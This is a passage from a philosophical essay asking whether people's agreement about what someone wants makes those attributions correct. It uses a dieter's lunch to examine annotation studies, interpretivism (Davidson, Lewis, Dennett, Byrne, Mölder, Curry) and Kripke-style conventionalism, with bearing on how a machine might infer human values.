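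They warn that this measure is harsh. If two raters each see a trace of just one value in a post, but not the same one, they agree on 17 of the 19 values and still get a correlation of about −0.05. Posts in which neither rater saw any values are left out of the calculation, even though the raters agree on them completely. Rank correlation therefore has nearly the opposite fault to raw agreement, which counts every value that neither rater saw as full agreement.

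One of the posts reads "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it saw concern for all people, and nobody saw tradition, but they were divided about humility. Across the posts the researchers set aside for testing, an individual's rating differed from the average of the others by about 1.6 points for humility and for caring, but by only 0.4 for personal security. The lower figure for personal security may again be partly due to rarity, because raters will agree on 0 for a value that hardly ever comes up.

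Carelessness does not explain all of this disagreement. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues could also predict a rater's verdicts better when they knew the rater's answers to 25 calibration questions. This complicates Armstrong's explanation of why people agree. If people read others with the machinery they use on themselves, people with different values should also differ in what they see in others.

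Some studies report much closer agreement. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators judged which values were present in 240 texts generated by a language model, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81. In *MAVEN*, kappa ranged from 0.757 to 0.878, but the annotators worked from a detailed rubric with twelve indicators to mark for each dimension. A rubric sets the assumptions annotators use, so their agreement shows that they can apply the same rules, but it shows much less about what they would have said without them.

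Values are harder to agree on when people are arguing about policy. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators read the reasons that residents of a Dutch municipality had given for their choices about energy policy. They agreed well about the topic of each answer but much less about its sentiment, its emotion or the values behind it. An energy policy usually trades some of one good for more of another, so two readers can easily agree on what a resident is talking about but disagree on what matters most to that resident.

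### Was it a mistake?

Interpreting Ann's lunch is harder than naming the values in a text. To decide whether Ann chose it deliberately or is a dieter who lapsed, interpreters must also agree on whether she made a mistake, and even the standard of rationality for judging that is in dispute.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a dispute over a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this rule, if two options lead to the same result in some circumstance, that result should not affect which of them you choose. Many people make choices that break the rule. Slovic and Tversky gave people choices of this type along with arguments for and against the rule, and many still rejected it. Someone who accepts Savage's rule will conclude that these people made a mistake, while the people themselves will say they chose what they wanted. They had read the arguments,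 so haste does not easily explain their disagreement with Savage.

A person may also judge the same choice differently depending on what is on their mind. In the five experiments of *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice* (2017), people who had been led to think about self-control were less likely to see their choices as reflecting their preferences, even when the choices were unrelated to the original topic. Reading an article about willpower might therefore be enough to make Ann regard her lunch as a lapse, even if it told her nothing new about the lunch.

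Linguistics provides weaker evidence that evaluations of conduct are hard to agree on. Annotators in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) sorted evaluative language into expressions of feeling, appreciation of things, and judgement of people's behaviour. On average, they agreed least about judgement. But they were classifying a writer's words, and did not have to decide whether anyone had acted badly or irrationally.

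### People from different cultures

Joan Miller's 1984 study, which Armstrong cites, compared Americans in Chicago with Hindus in Mysore, according to the Goethe-Institut. Miller asked them to explain everyday actions and counted how often they referred to the person's character or attitudes and how often to the situation. The Americans emphasized the person more, and this difference was larger among adults than among children, according to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook summary of her data. This is further evidence that upbringing plays a part.

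People in the two places may act for different reasons, so differences in explanation need not mean that one group is wrong. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, ran six studies in which middle-class Indians and North Americans chose among consumer products. Both groups formed preferences at similar speeds, but the North Americans' choices followed their preferences more closely. An interpreter who assumes that people pick what they like best would therefore infer the Indians' preferences less accurately. A machine might need different normative assumptions for the two groups, and agreement among Americans would not reveal this.

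*Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) found that, in reports of the same crimes, English-language newspapers put more weight on the criminal's character and Chinese-language newspapers put more on the circumstances. American and Chinese students also saw different causes in social events but not in physical ones. Different behaviour can't explain these results, and the disagreement seems to concern people in particular rather than cause and effect in general.

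In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, the psychologist Angeline Lillard (1997) describes cultures that explain behaviour in unfamiliar ways. The Azande of central Africa attributed to witchcraft some behaviour that Americans would attribute to the person. Ilongot men in the Philippines said they went headhunting because of "heavy" feelings in the *rinawa*. The word is usually translated as "mind" or "heart", but plants have a *rinawa* too, and a person's *rinawa* wanders during dreams. In other societies, people hold that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, a norm that *God's mind on morality* calls the "opacity of mind". People who follow this norm may still guess privately at what others want, but they might not share those guesses with a researcher who asked.

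### Shared concepts and shared verdicts

The most extensive evidence of similarity across cultures comes from written language. In *The 3d Mind Model Characterizes How People Understand Mental States*, Thornton, Wolf and colleagues (2022) analysed 163 million English-language tweets from 57 countries, web pages in 17 languages, and texts from four historical societies spanning more than 2,000 years. They measured similarity in meaning using word embeddings, which assign similar lists of numbers to words that tend to appear near the same words. In every country, language and historical society, three dimensions helped to predict which mental states had similar meanings: how rational or emotional a state is, how much it affects other people, and how pleasant it is.

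This is good evidence that people organise their concepts of mental states in partly similar ways. The tweets add less support than one might expect from their number, since people who write in English already share a language, but that objection doesn't apply to the 17 languages or the historical texts. People's concepts could still differ greatly. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann (2021), in *Mind*, notes that ethnographers everywhere describe people who think, feel and hope, but that cultures differ over what thought can do and where the mind ends and the world begins.

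People can also share concepts without agreeing about a particular person. Everyone at Ann's table may think that craving is an emotional state and that resolve is a more rational one, yet disagree about which one motivated her at lunch. The raters in Epstein and colleagues' study had the same training on what each value means, but they agreed only weakly about the posts.

Lillard hypothesizes that people in different cultures may explain some acts, such as getting a drink of water, in similar ways, and others, such as causing a serious accident, very differently. In a familiar setting, getting a drink has one obvious purpose. Armstrong's angry man is probably a similar case, although *From Text to Thought* describes a long-running debate over whether even the categories of emotion are universal. Agreement is less reliable when an act involves a trade-off between values, when interpreters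 must decide whether it was a mistake, or when they grew up in a different culture from the person they are judging. Ann's lunch meets the first two conditions. A machine would also most need human agreement in such cases, since it could infer from almost any plausible set of assumptions that someone who reaches for a glass of water wants a drink.

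## Is a correct attribution whatever a good interpreter would say?

Ann's sister, her doctor and a stranger may disagree about what Ann wanted at lunch. If agreement among actual interpreters made attributions correct, there would then be no correct answer. On a more careful version of the constitutive reading, Ann wants to avoid cake if someone who knew enough about her and reasoned well would say that she does. This is a form of interpretivism, the view that a person's mental states are those a suitable interpretation would assign. In *Interpretivism*, the philosopher Alex Byrne finds this view in the work of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. He calls it a "bold conjecture" because it leaves no gap between our best judgements of what people believe and desire and the truth about them.

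### What makes an interpretation the best one?

Davidson, in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), asks how someone could interpret a speaker without understanding her language or knowing her beliefs and intentions in detail. He calls this radical interpretation. Suppose the speaker holds "Es regnet" to be true whenever it rains nearby. She may mean that it is raining and believe it, or she may mean that it is sunny and be badly mistaken about the weather. The interpreter has to work out meaning and belief together, and the evidence alone determines neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter makes the speaker as intelligible as possible and takes her to be a rational agent whose beliefs and desires are broadly like the interpreter's own (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). For Davidson,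 the most charitable interpretation determines what the speaker believes and wants.

Davidson accepts some indeterminacy, which he compares to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong, and no fact decides between the two. Ann's announcement allows a similar choice. By "dieting" she may mean that she eats cake only at lunch, in which case she kept to her diet, or she may mean what other people mean, in which case she lapsed. But the comparison with temperature doesn't fit this case, because water freezes at the same point on either scale, whereas a machine that orders Ann's lunch should order cake on one interpretation and not on the other.

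Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, sets a similar problem, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Lewis proposes six principles that constrain the answer. Charity requires that Karl believe and desire roughly what he ought to, which is generally what we would believe and desire in his place. Rationalisation requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Truthfulness requires that he assert only what he thinks is very probably true. The other principles require that his sentences have simple and systematic meanings, that his attitudes show in how he is disposed to speak, and that those attitudes be the same whichever language we use to describe them.

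Lewis expected small ambiguities to remain, such as whether a word applies to rabbits or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits. He did not expect two interpretations to satisfy all six principles perfectly and still attribute radically different desires to Karl. If they did, he thought, this would only prove that we had not yet found all the principles.

Dennett judges interpretations by how well they predict behaviour. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature, as we do for a pot on a burner. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do, as we do for an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. This works well for people and for chess computers. Curry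 (2020) explains in *Interpretivism and norms* that, for Dennett, what a person believes depends on the most usefully predictive interpretation of her behaviour, whether or not it makes her as intelligible as possible. Two interpretations can tie as the most usefully predictive, and then no further fact determines which is right. Dennett thinks such ties matter to metaphysics but are "practically negligible".

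### Ann's lunch under two theories

Lewis's principles exclude two of the four versions of Ann. Perverse Ann always aims at the worst outcome, so her desires never give her a good reason for what she does. Habitual Ann announces her diet by rote, which breaks the principle of truthfulness. She also wants nothing, whereas we would want something in her place.

Choosing between deliberate Ann and the lapsed dieter is harder. Rationalisation favours deliberate Ann, who had a good reason to eat the cake because she wanted it. Truthfulness favours the lapsed dieter, since deliberate Ann announced a diet only because she valued saying she was on one. Charity could favour either, because an interpreter who would put health first in Ann's place will find a lapse, and one who would want a treat at lunch will not. Perhaps the best interpretation is that Ann wanted both the cake and the diet, and acted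 on her desire for the cake. But this leaves open whether eating it was a mistake, which the machine needs to determine. The answer depends on how much weight each principle gets, and the principles don't settle that.

Dennett's theory does not at first favor any of the four versions of Ann, because each predicts exactly what she did. The assumption of rationality then excludes perverse Ann. Habitual Ann is excluded too, since predicting someone from a fixed routine is closer to the design stance. An interpreter can choose between the other two by comparing what else they predict. Someone who has heard only that Ann is a lapsed dieter would expect her to thank a friend who hides the cake, while someone who has heard only that she wanted it would expect her to complain. If she says thank you, defenders of deliberate Ann have to give her another desire to explain it. Over a lifetime such additions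 would accumulate, and the account that needed fewer would be much more useful for prediction.

However, usefulness can't rule out an account that reverses the lapsed dieter's wants, because that account predicts the same behaviour. Every account of a person has a counterpart like this, with opposite wants and the same predictions. Dennett can only choose between them by assuming that people broadly pursue what they want. That assumption is sensible, but predictive success doesn't support it over the assumption that people broadly act against what they want.

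### Judgements that determine the facts

A good interpreter might always be right about Ann in either of two ways, which Byrne distinguishes using work by the philosopher Crispin Wright. An astronomer who counts a planet's moons correctly is tracking a fact that would be the same whatever she thought, and she gets it right through skill or luck. With some concepts, though, we may be able to know a priori, without investigation, that our best judgements are correct. Wright says that such judgements determine the concept's extension, the set of things it applies to. Byrne's example is moral goodness. Many people find it odd to suppose that there are moral facts nobody could ever discover, so they might hold that a state of affairs is good if and only if an idealised, impartial human being would judge it good.

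This claim is interesting only if we can describe the ideal judge without mentioning the right answers. The number of moons is whatever an astronomer who never makes mistakes about moons would say it is, but only because we defined the astronomer as someone who is always right about them. We could say the same about any subject. Wright therefore rules out "whatever it takes" descriptions of the judge. Ann's ideal interpreter can have perfect eyesight, a perfect memory and film of every meal Ann has eaten, but we can't stipulate that the interpreter knows what Ann wants.

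The same rule applies to the suggestion that the standard is what people would agree on with full information. If full information includes what Ann wants, the suggestion is empty. If it includes only how she behaves, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it doesn't settle what she wants, so the answer depends on how the interpreters reason from her behavior.

Byrne states interpretivism for beliefs. Adapted to Ann's desire, his formula becomes:

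Ann wants to avoid cake if and only if an appropriately informed Ideal Interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute that desire to her.

The formula doesn't mention actual interpreters. If Ann's sister, her doctor and the stranger all agree about her but the Ideal Interpreter would disagree with them, they are all wrong. Their agreement could at most be evidence of what the Ideal Interpreter would say.

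The formula is also weaker than the constitutive reading. "If and only if" works in both directions, and Byrne sees no obvious reason to treat either side as more basic. The Ideal Interpreter has beliefs of her own, so the formula presupposes facts about minds and can't explain where they come from. Someone could accept that the Ideal Interpreter would always be right about Ann and still deny that the interpreter's verdicts make the attributions correct.

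### Byrne's objections

Byrne considers two candidates for the Ideal Interpreter and rejects both. The Homely Interpreter, whom he associates with Dennett, uses our everyday methods, whatever they are, but never misapplies them or loses concentration. The Radical Interpreter, whom he associates with Davidson, works like a scientist in a completely unfamiliar land, with only a record of what people utter and when.

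His most important objection concerns thoughts that never show. Someone walking alone glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. He believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew only what he actually did would miss this. If the walker had met a rabbit hunter, he would have mentioned the rabbit. So the interpreter has to know what the walker would have done in countless situations that never arose. Real interpreters don't know this, and an interpreter who did would no longer be an idealised version of an ordinary person or an anthropologist. The objection applies to desires too. Ann may want the cheesecake for a moment while she reads the menu and never show it.

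Byrne also points out that the Homely Interpreter has to understand the language of the people she interprets, and nothing guarantees that she would learn it by everyday methods. Observing a person could also destroy one of his beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is watching him. Wright avoids this last problem with what he calls "provisional equations". They cover only what a person would believe if the interpreter were there, so they leave out people nobody is interpreting. This would be a serious omission in Ann's case if she wants cake when she is alone but stops wanting it when her doctor sits down beside her.

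An interpretivist could make the weaker claim that the Ideal Interpreter may miss some mental states but is right about those she attributes. Byrne replies with the example of a man who looks at a cup, says it is there and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He seems to believe there is a cup, but he may think it is a clever illusion and be playing along. To rule this out, the interpreter would again have to know what the man would have done in other circumstances. Byrne thinks his objections to the full version are together conclusive, and he calls interpretivism "far fetched and exaggerated".

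Byrne doesn't count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine Karl's desires, not how anyone could find them out. The unseen rabbit isn't a problem for Lewis, because the physical facts he allows himself include what would have happened in other circumstances. But knowing what Ann would do in other circumstances doesn't help choose among the four versions of her, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already allows for that knowledge.

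### What has to be idealised?

Anyone who appeals to an ideal interpreter has to explain how that interpreter is better than Ann's sister. The most innocent improvement is to give her more information, because she can learn, without assuming anything about what people value, that Ann thanked the waiter for taking the cake away. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and Byrne leaves this to ordinary people. If they think that sweating or reddening ears matter, the Homely Interpreter knows about them.

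Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Under Lewis's version, an interpreter also makes assumptions about what people want, so two interpreters who follow it equally well may attribute different desires to Ann if their own desires differ. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis concedes that he had stated his problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind. Ann's interpreter could use facts about other people as further evidence, but would have to assume that Ann resembles them.

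Consistency may apply to the interpreter or to Ann. Nobody would object to an interpreter applying her own rules consistently, although bad rules will still give bad results. Requiring Ann's wants to be consistent assumes something about Ann. It counts against any interpretation on which she wanted both to eat the cake and to refuse it, even though she may have wanted both.

The Homely Interpreter follows the rules that people already follow, so she avoids these choices only if everyone follows the same rules. But the Americans and Indians in Joan Miller's study explained behaviour differently. Idealising each group could produce two interpreters who know everything about how Ann behaves and make no mistakes, but still disagree about what she wants.

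### Mölder's ordinary interpreters

The philosopher Bruno Mölder defends a version of interpretivism without an ideal interpreter, which he calls the ascription theory. On this theory, a person has a desire if and only if it is "canonically ascribable" to her. In *Mind Re-ascribed*, Mölder (2018) explains that an ascription is canonical if it comes close to the best overall fit with the evidence and would not need revision. The evidence includes the person's behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states.

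Mölder objects that an ideal interpreter would set a standard that people could meet only by luck. She would know all the evidence and weigh it perfectly, so even our good attributions would usually differ a little from hers, and we would never know when we had matched her. He thinks attributing minds to one another would make no sense if ordinary interpreters could not, even in principle, find out what people want. This is not a strong argument, because measurements of length are never exactly right either, and they are still useful. Mölder would reply that lengths, unlike desires, exist independently of how people measure them, but whether desires exist independently of interpretation is the point in dispute.

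Henry Jackman, a critic of Mölder's, suggested a better argument for Mölder's looser standard. There is no complete set of rules for weighing the evidence about a person, so even an ideal interpreter might not find a single best answer. If she didn't, and her verdict were the standard, nothing would determine what anyone wants. Mölder's standard avoids this by letting a range of good ascriptions count as correct.

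Unlike Davidson and Dennett, Mölder doesn't require an interpreter to presume that people are rational. She only has to find links between what they do and what they think and want, and those links can be irrational. His theory therefore suits the lapsed dieter, who acts against her own aims. Perverse Ann also acts irrationally, so he must exclude her on other grounds. As Curry describes the theory, an ascription counts only if competent members of the community have no warranted objection to it, and most people would object to perverse Ann.

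Mölder denies that his standard is normative in any deep sense. He says it sorts ascriptions into two groups, and that his principles only tell people how to proceed if they want to ascribe mental states. But we can't derive the standard from observing Ann, so it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The theory therefore depends on whether a community's shared rules can make an attribution correct.

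### The priest and the deacon

Devin Sanchez Curry argues that interpretivists should stop looking for a single standard. In his example, a priest and a deacon discuss a parishioner who attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but has said in Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The priest and deacon agree about how she behaves, thinks and feels. The deacon concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection, because she questions what the Church teaches. The priest concludes that she does, because he thinks taking part in the life of the Church is the surest sign of belief.

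Davidson would say that at least one of the interpreters lacks evidence or has reasoned badly. Dennett would favour whoever predicts parishioners better, and Mölder would favour whoever follows the community's standard. Curry thinks both can be right. On his view, each interpreter has a model of what someone who believes in the resurrection is like, and an attribution is correct if the person matches the attributor's model. He compares this to colour, since a raspberry may look dull red to a person and bright red to a black bear without either misperceiving it.

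Curry's main argument is that people attribute beliefs for many purposes, including predicting and making sense of what others do, passing judgement, influencing behaviour and managing impressions. There is no reason to expect one model to be best for all of these. Interpretivists can therefore deny that any norm of interpretation determines what people believe, as Curry prefers, or accept that different norms do so for different purposes. In both cases, what the parishioner believes can be indeterminate between interpreters. Unlike Dennett, Curry thinks this indeterminacy sometimes matters in practice, because the priest would try to strengthen her belief and the deacon would try to instil it.

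If the same holds for desires, Ann's sister and her doctor could know everything about how Ann behaves, thinks and feels and still disagree about what she wants without either being wrong. The sister might equate what people want with the plans they announce, and the doctor with what they choose when nobody is pressing them. Ann's own view would be a third attribution, and it would not automatically override theirs.

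Curry's theory still allows interpreters to be wrong. When Ann reveals on Tuesday that she announced the diet only to please her sister, everyone learns something new about how she is disposed to act and feel. They were wrong on Monday because their models didn't fit her. But if the doctor adopts the sister's model without learning anything new, Curry would say that he was right both before and after.

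This makes agreement almost irrelevant to correctness. If a hundred people agree about Ann and one person with an unusual model disagrees, all of them may be right. Their agreement shows only that the hundred have similar models. Curry thinks communities have good practical reasons to encourage similar models, but that being unusual doesn't make a dissenter's attribution any less true. Someone programming a machine to order Ann's meals would still have to choose a model, and on Curry's view the choice would depend on the model's purpose.

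### The realist's objection

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two ways of thinking about belief. Realists think having a particular belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about a person that observers can often guess correctly. On the opposing view, it is more like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends on what one is interested in. A realist about desires will say that everyone who interprets Ann could call her a lapsed dieter and be wrong, just as all her doctors could miss an infection.

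McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, similarly objects to Davidson that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which he considers absurd. One can say something similar about desires. Perhaps we can begin to interpret strangers only by assuming that they want roughly what we want, but this doesn't guarantee that they do.

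Dennett accepts neither view as it stands, and replies that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which a Martian charts the physical course of events and an Earthling predicts the outcome by thinking about what people believe and want. The prediction's success would seem miraculous to someone who lacked the Earthling's method, so the Martian has evidently missed something real. But the pattern in Ann's behaviour is the same on all four accounts of her, so the fact that it is real doesn't show which of the four sets of wants she has.

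Mölder thinks that realists misunderstand what kind of thing a desire is. He compares desires to dust, borrowing an example from Dennett, who pointed out that gold has a hidden nature for scientists to discover, whereas they could never discover that dust was really something else. Suppose that a man meets every ordinary condition for wanting to watch a baseball game, but neuroscientists announce that his brain lacks some hidden property and that he therefore doesn't want to watch it. Most people would think that the scientists were no longer talking about desire.

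This is persuasive for the baseball fan because all the ordinary signs support the same attribution. In Ann's case the signs conflict, and most people would probably think a brain scan relevant if it could show that she was struggling against an impulse as she ate. Mölder himself accepts that neuroscience can affect how people judge self-control.

Curry suggests a way for the two sides to coexist. He distinguishes the attitudes that people attribute to one another in everyday life from the inner states that some cognitive scientists posit to explain how minds work. He takes no position on whether such states exist, but if they do, whether a person has one doesn't depend on who is interpreting her. So even an interpretivist can accept that if such a state made Ann eat the cake, all her interpreters could agree about it and be wrong.

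## Can a shared convention make an attribution correct?

A chess move is legal because the players' shared rules allow it. Conventionalism about values holds that a community's shared rules similarly determine which attributions of values are correct. Mölder's ascription theory comes close to this view. If conventionalism is right, Ann wants to avoid cake as long as people who follow the local rules for talking about wants would say that she does, and no ideal interpreter is needed.

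The best-known argument for giving a community this kind of role is about the meaning of words. Saul Kripke presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke did not endorse the argument and suspected that Wittgenstein would have disliked some of his formulations, so philosophers often attribute it to an imaginary author, "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

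### Plus and quus

The argument starts from an addition problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains in detail. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because you have always used "plus" for another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

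The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that you meant addition. He lets you cite anything you have ever done or thought. Your past answers don't help, because they fit both addition and the sceptic's alternative function. An instruction you once gave yourself doesn't help either, because its words could have had equally odd meanings. Your dispositions, the answers you would give if asked, don't settle the question because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit may mean addition and do it badly, or may mean some other function and compute it correctly.

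Interpreters of Ann face the same choice when they ask whether the cake was a lapse or what she wanted. Blackburn (1984) compares two calculators in *The Individual Strikes Back*. One was designed to add but has a hardware fault, and the other was designed to compute the function that the fault produces. The two could be physically identical, so nothing inside either machine makes its answers right or wrong. Blackburn thinks a wider set of dispositions may help, because someone who means addition will usually withdraw a wrong answer after checking it. Ann might similarly regret the cake. But expressing regret is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers all her behaviour.

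Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about you determines what you mean. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts this, but thinks people can still talk about meaning. He asks when people may say that someone means addition, and what use it is to say so. Smith may say it of Jones if Jones's answers agree often enough with those Smith is inclined to give. Saying so is useful because, for example, a grocer and a customer who agree on how to use "five" and "apple" can do business. The account doesn't apply to a person considered entirely alone, because whatever seemed right to her would be right.

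One can resist the sceptic's half of the argument. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, notes that a finite record never proves a general hypothesis on any subject, but that this doesn't make all the hypotheses equally reasonable. This reply doesn't help with Ann, since the theorem assumes an interpreter who already knows everything she would do. Another reply does apply to her. Perhaps meaning addition by "plus" is a fact in its own right, which we can't restate in terms of behaviour or dispositions. If wanting is like that too, Ann may simply want to avoid cake, even though her behaviour doesn't prove it.

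### From adding to wanting

If the sceptic is right, though, no fact about Ann determines what she wants. Kripke's solution, applied to values, is that people around her still have rules for when they may say that she wants something. If she announces a diet, looks unhappy after eating cake and thanks a friend for hiding the rest, her sister may say that she wants to avoid cake. Saying so is useful because it helps people decide what to serve her.

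The constitutive reading needs more than this. Kripke says explicitly that he is not giving conditions under which it is true that someone means addition, because that would require the kind of fact the sceptic has ruled out. If Ann's sister, her doctor and the stranger agree that she wants to avoid cake, each of them may be entitled to say so, but their agreement doesn't make it a fact. Applied to values, Kripke's solution is therefore closer to the practical reading.

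A defender could reply with Wittgenstein's view that calling a statement true adds nothing to making it. On this view, anyone entitled to say that Ann wants to avoid cake is also entitled to call that statement true. Blackburn uses this view of truth to defend ordinary talk of facts about meaning. But people can be entitled to call something true and later have to take it back, as Ann's family did when she admitted announcing the diet only to please her sister.

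The analogy has another weakness. To check whether Jones means addition, Smith compares Jones's answers with his own. Ann's interpreters instead compare their verdicts about her with one another's. Ann can also want something that none of them wants without misunderstanding anything.

A community could decide what the word "want" means without deciding who wants what. Blackburn says he would still be right that 57 + 68 is 125 if everyone else suddenly started saying 5, and right that daffodils are yellow whatever everyone else said. English speakers determine which colour "yellow" stands for, but they can't change the colour of daffodils by agreeing about it.

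The philosopher Paul Horwich defends a community-use theory, according to which a person means by a word whatever it means in her linguistic community. If Ann said she was "dieting" but privately made an exception for lunch, then on this view she still said what other English speakers would have said with that word, and eating the cake broke the diet she had announced. The theory would not settle whether she wanted to keep to that diet.

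### Can everyone be wrong together?

A conventionalist could go further than Kripke and say that correctness simply is agreement with the community. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, finds a view of this kind about language in an earlier book by Wright, and objects that people often share their mistakes. On a dark night, Boghossian might call a horsey-looking cow a horse, and so might 17,000 people just like him. If the community's use determines what is correct, they are all right about the cow, and "horse" has meant something like "horse or horsey-looking cow" all along.

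The same thing could happen with wants. Suppose nearly everyone believes that people who announce a diet want to diet, even when they announce it only to please a relative. If agreement makes attributions correct, then either the people who are only trying to please a relative really want to diet, or "wants to diet" also applies to people who want to please a relative. Neither is what Ann's sister meant when she said Ann wanted to diet.

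The conventionalist might answer that agreement is only a replacement for the ordinary idea of truth, and the best one available if the sceptic is right. Boghossian grants that independent agreement usually gives people some reason to accept a judgement, but objects that the replacement gives the wrong results, since it counts some cows as horses.

The conventionalist could instead count only the verdicts that people reach in good conditions, such as daylight or, in Ann's case, after a long and frank conversation. This would handle the cow example. But Boghossian points out that once some of the community's verdicts count and others don't, there is no obvious reason to consult a community. One person's verdicts in good conditions might do just as well. The conventionalist also has to say what good conditions are without assuming the right answer, as a defender of the ideal interpreter does.

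### Who decides whether people agree?

To find out whether Ann's sister and her doctor agree, someone has to interpret them. Both may say "Ann wants to avoid cake", but the doctor may mean that Ann would avoid it if she thought clearly, and the sister may mean that Ann is trying to avoid it now. If attributions are correct only because interpreters agree, then the claim that the sister and the doctor believe the same thing about Ann is correct only if other interpreters agree on it. The claim that those interpreters agree requires further agreement in turn, and so on. A conventionalist can stop this regress by applying the theory only to wants and treating beliefs and meanings as ordinary facts, but she would then have to explain why wants are different.

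Kripke considers a similar worry about his own account, that people in another form of life might understand even the word "agreement" in some odd way. He replies that Wittgenstein is describing a practice and has to describe it in some language. The reply is fair, but Boghossian argues that it also allows a rule that doesn't mention a community: people may say that Jones means addition if he has given the sum for most of the problems put to him so far.

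Boghossian thinks this is the rule people really follow. If Smith knew that he was drunk or going senile, he would require Jones's answers to match those of somebody who adds reliably rather than his own. Similarly, Ann's doctor ignores a colleague's opinion of Ann if he knows that the colleague is a hopeless judge of people. Smith can check who adds reliably, but it is much less clear how the doctor could check who is a reliable judge of wants.

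Blackburn argues that a community is in no better position than an individual to answer the sceptic. Its members have also done only a finite number of sums, so their practice fits more than one function. He imagines a community whose members all understood their teachers differently but happen to have given the same answers so far. If one person can't show that she means the same today as yesterday, a group can't show that its members mean the same as one another.

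Blackburn rejects a comparison between a community and an orchestra because judgements aim to be right about something other than the rest of the group. In an orchestra, if most players are playing notes from a C major chord, someone who plays C sharp is wrong by the orchestra's standard, even if there is no other standard for how the piece should go. A conventionalist about values could reply that judgements about wants, unlike judgements about sums, may have nothing beyond the group's agreement to be right about. That would save the comparison, but the conventionalist would be assuming what they have to prove.

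Hossein Khani, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, explains that on the account Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, there is no fact about what an individual or a group means, and people's agreement is a brute fact with no deeper explanation. Blackburn answers that if a community may treat its members as following rules without citing a fact about meaning, a person may treat herself the same way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a man who has always lived alone on an island finds a Rubik's cube and learns to solve it on demand. The man seems to be following principles whether or not anyone else exists.

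Wright's objection is more general. If nothing fixes what people mean, as the sceptic claims, then nothing fixes when they think it justified to say that Jones means addition, so Kripke's account of those conditions isn't factual either. Whether a sentence is true also depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, it is hard to see how any sentence could state a fact. Someone who uses the sceptic's argument to deny that there is a fact about what Ann wants therefore risks having to deny that there is a fact about whether her interpreters agree.

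### People who grow into a description

Kripke's community judges Jones by his answers. A stronger case for conventionalism is that communities also change the people they judge. Since the early 2000s, the philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued that "folk psychology", the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, is regulative. It works partly because people learn to think and act in ways others can understand, much as chess players can follow one another's games because they have all learned to play properly. When Ann says she wants to diet, she gives others a reason to expect her to refuse cake. If she then eats some, they may ask her to explain herself, and she may try harder to keep to her diet at dinner.

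In *Mindshaping* (2013), the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people could not interpret one another well unless they had first made one another similar. Any behaviour fits too many combinations of beliefs and desires for an interpreter to sort through, and Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a similar result for rewards and planners. According to Zawidzki, imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms narrow the range of people an interpreter is likely to meet. This offers another explanation for the agreement that impressed Armstrong, because people may interpret Ann the same way partly because she has learned to be the kind of person they know how to interpret.

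McGeer argues mainly from familiar practices such as explaining oneself, apologising and blaming. Zawidzki also draws on developmental psychology, including research on how closely children imitate adults. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), young children copied the steps an adult used to open a puzzle box, even steps they could see did nothing, while chimpanzees skipped the useless steps when the box was transparent. This is good evidence that children readily adopt other people's ways of doing things, but weaker evidence that they adopt the wants that others attribute to them.

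In 1975 Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen tested the effect of attribution on ten-year-old pupils. One group was told repeatedly that they were neat and tidy, and another group was told that they ought to be. The first group became considerably tidier than the second. So telling people what they are like can change what they do, and can work better than telling them what to do. But the experimenters measured litter, which doesn't show whether the children wanted a tidy classroom or wanted to live up to the teacher's good opinion.

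In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) go further and treat society as the source of preferences. Economists usually start with a person's preferences and work out what she will do. Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead model a person as something like a language model trained on her culture, which predicts how a pattern will continue and acts on the prediction. Very often the pattern is a question: "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They argue that tastes emerge from experience, social interaction and culture, so modelers don't have to specify them by hand.

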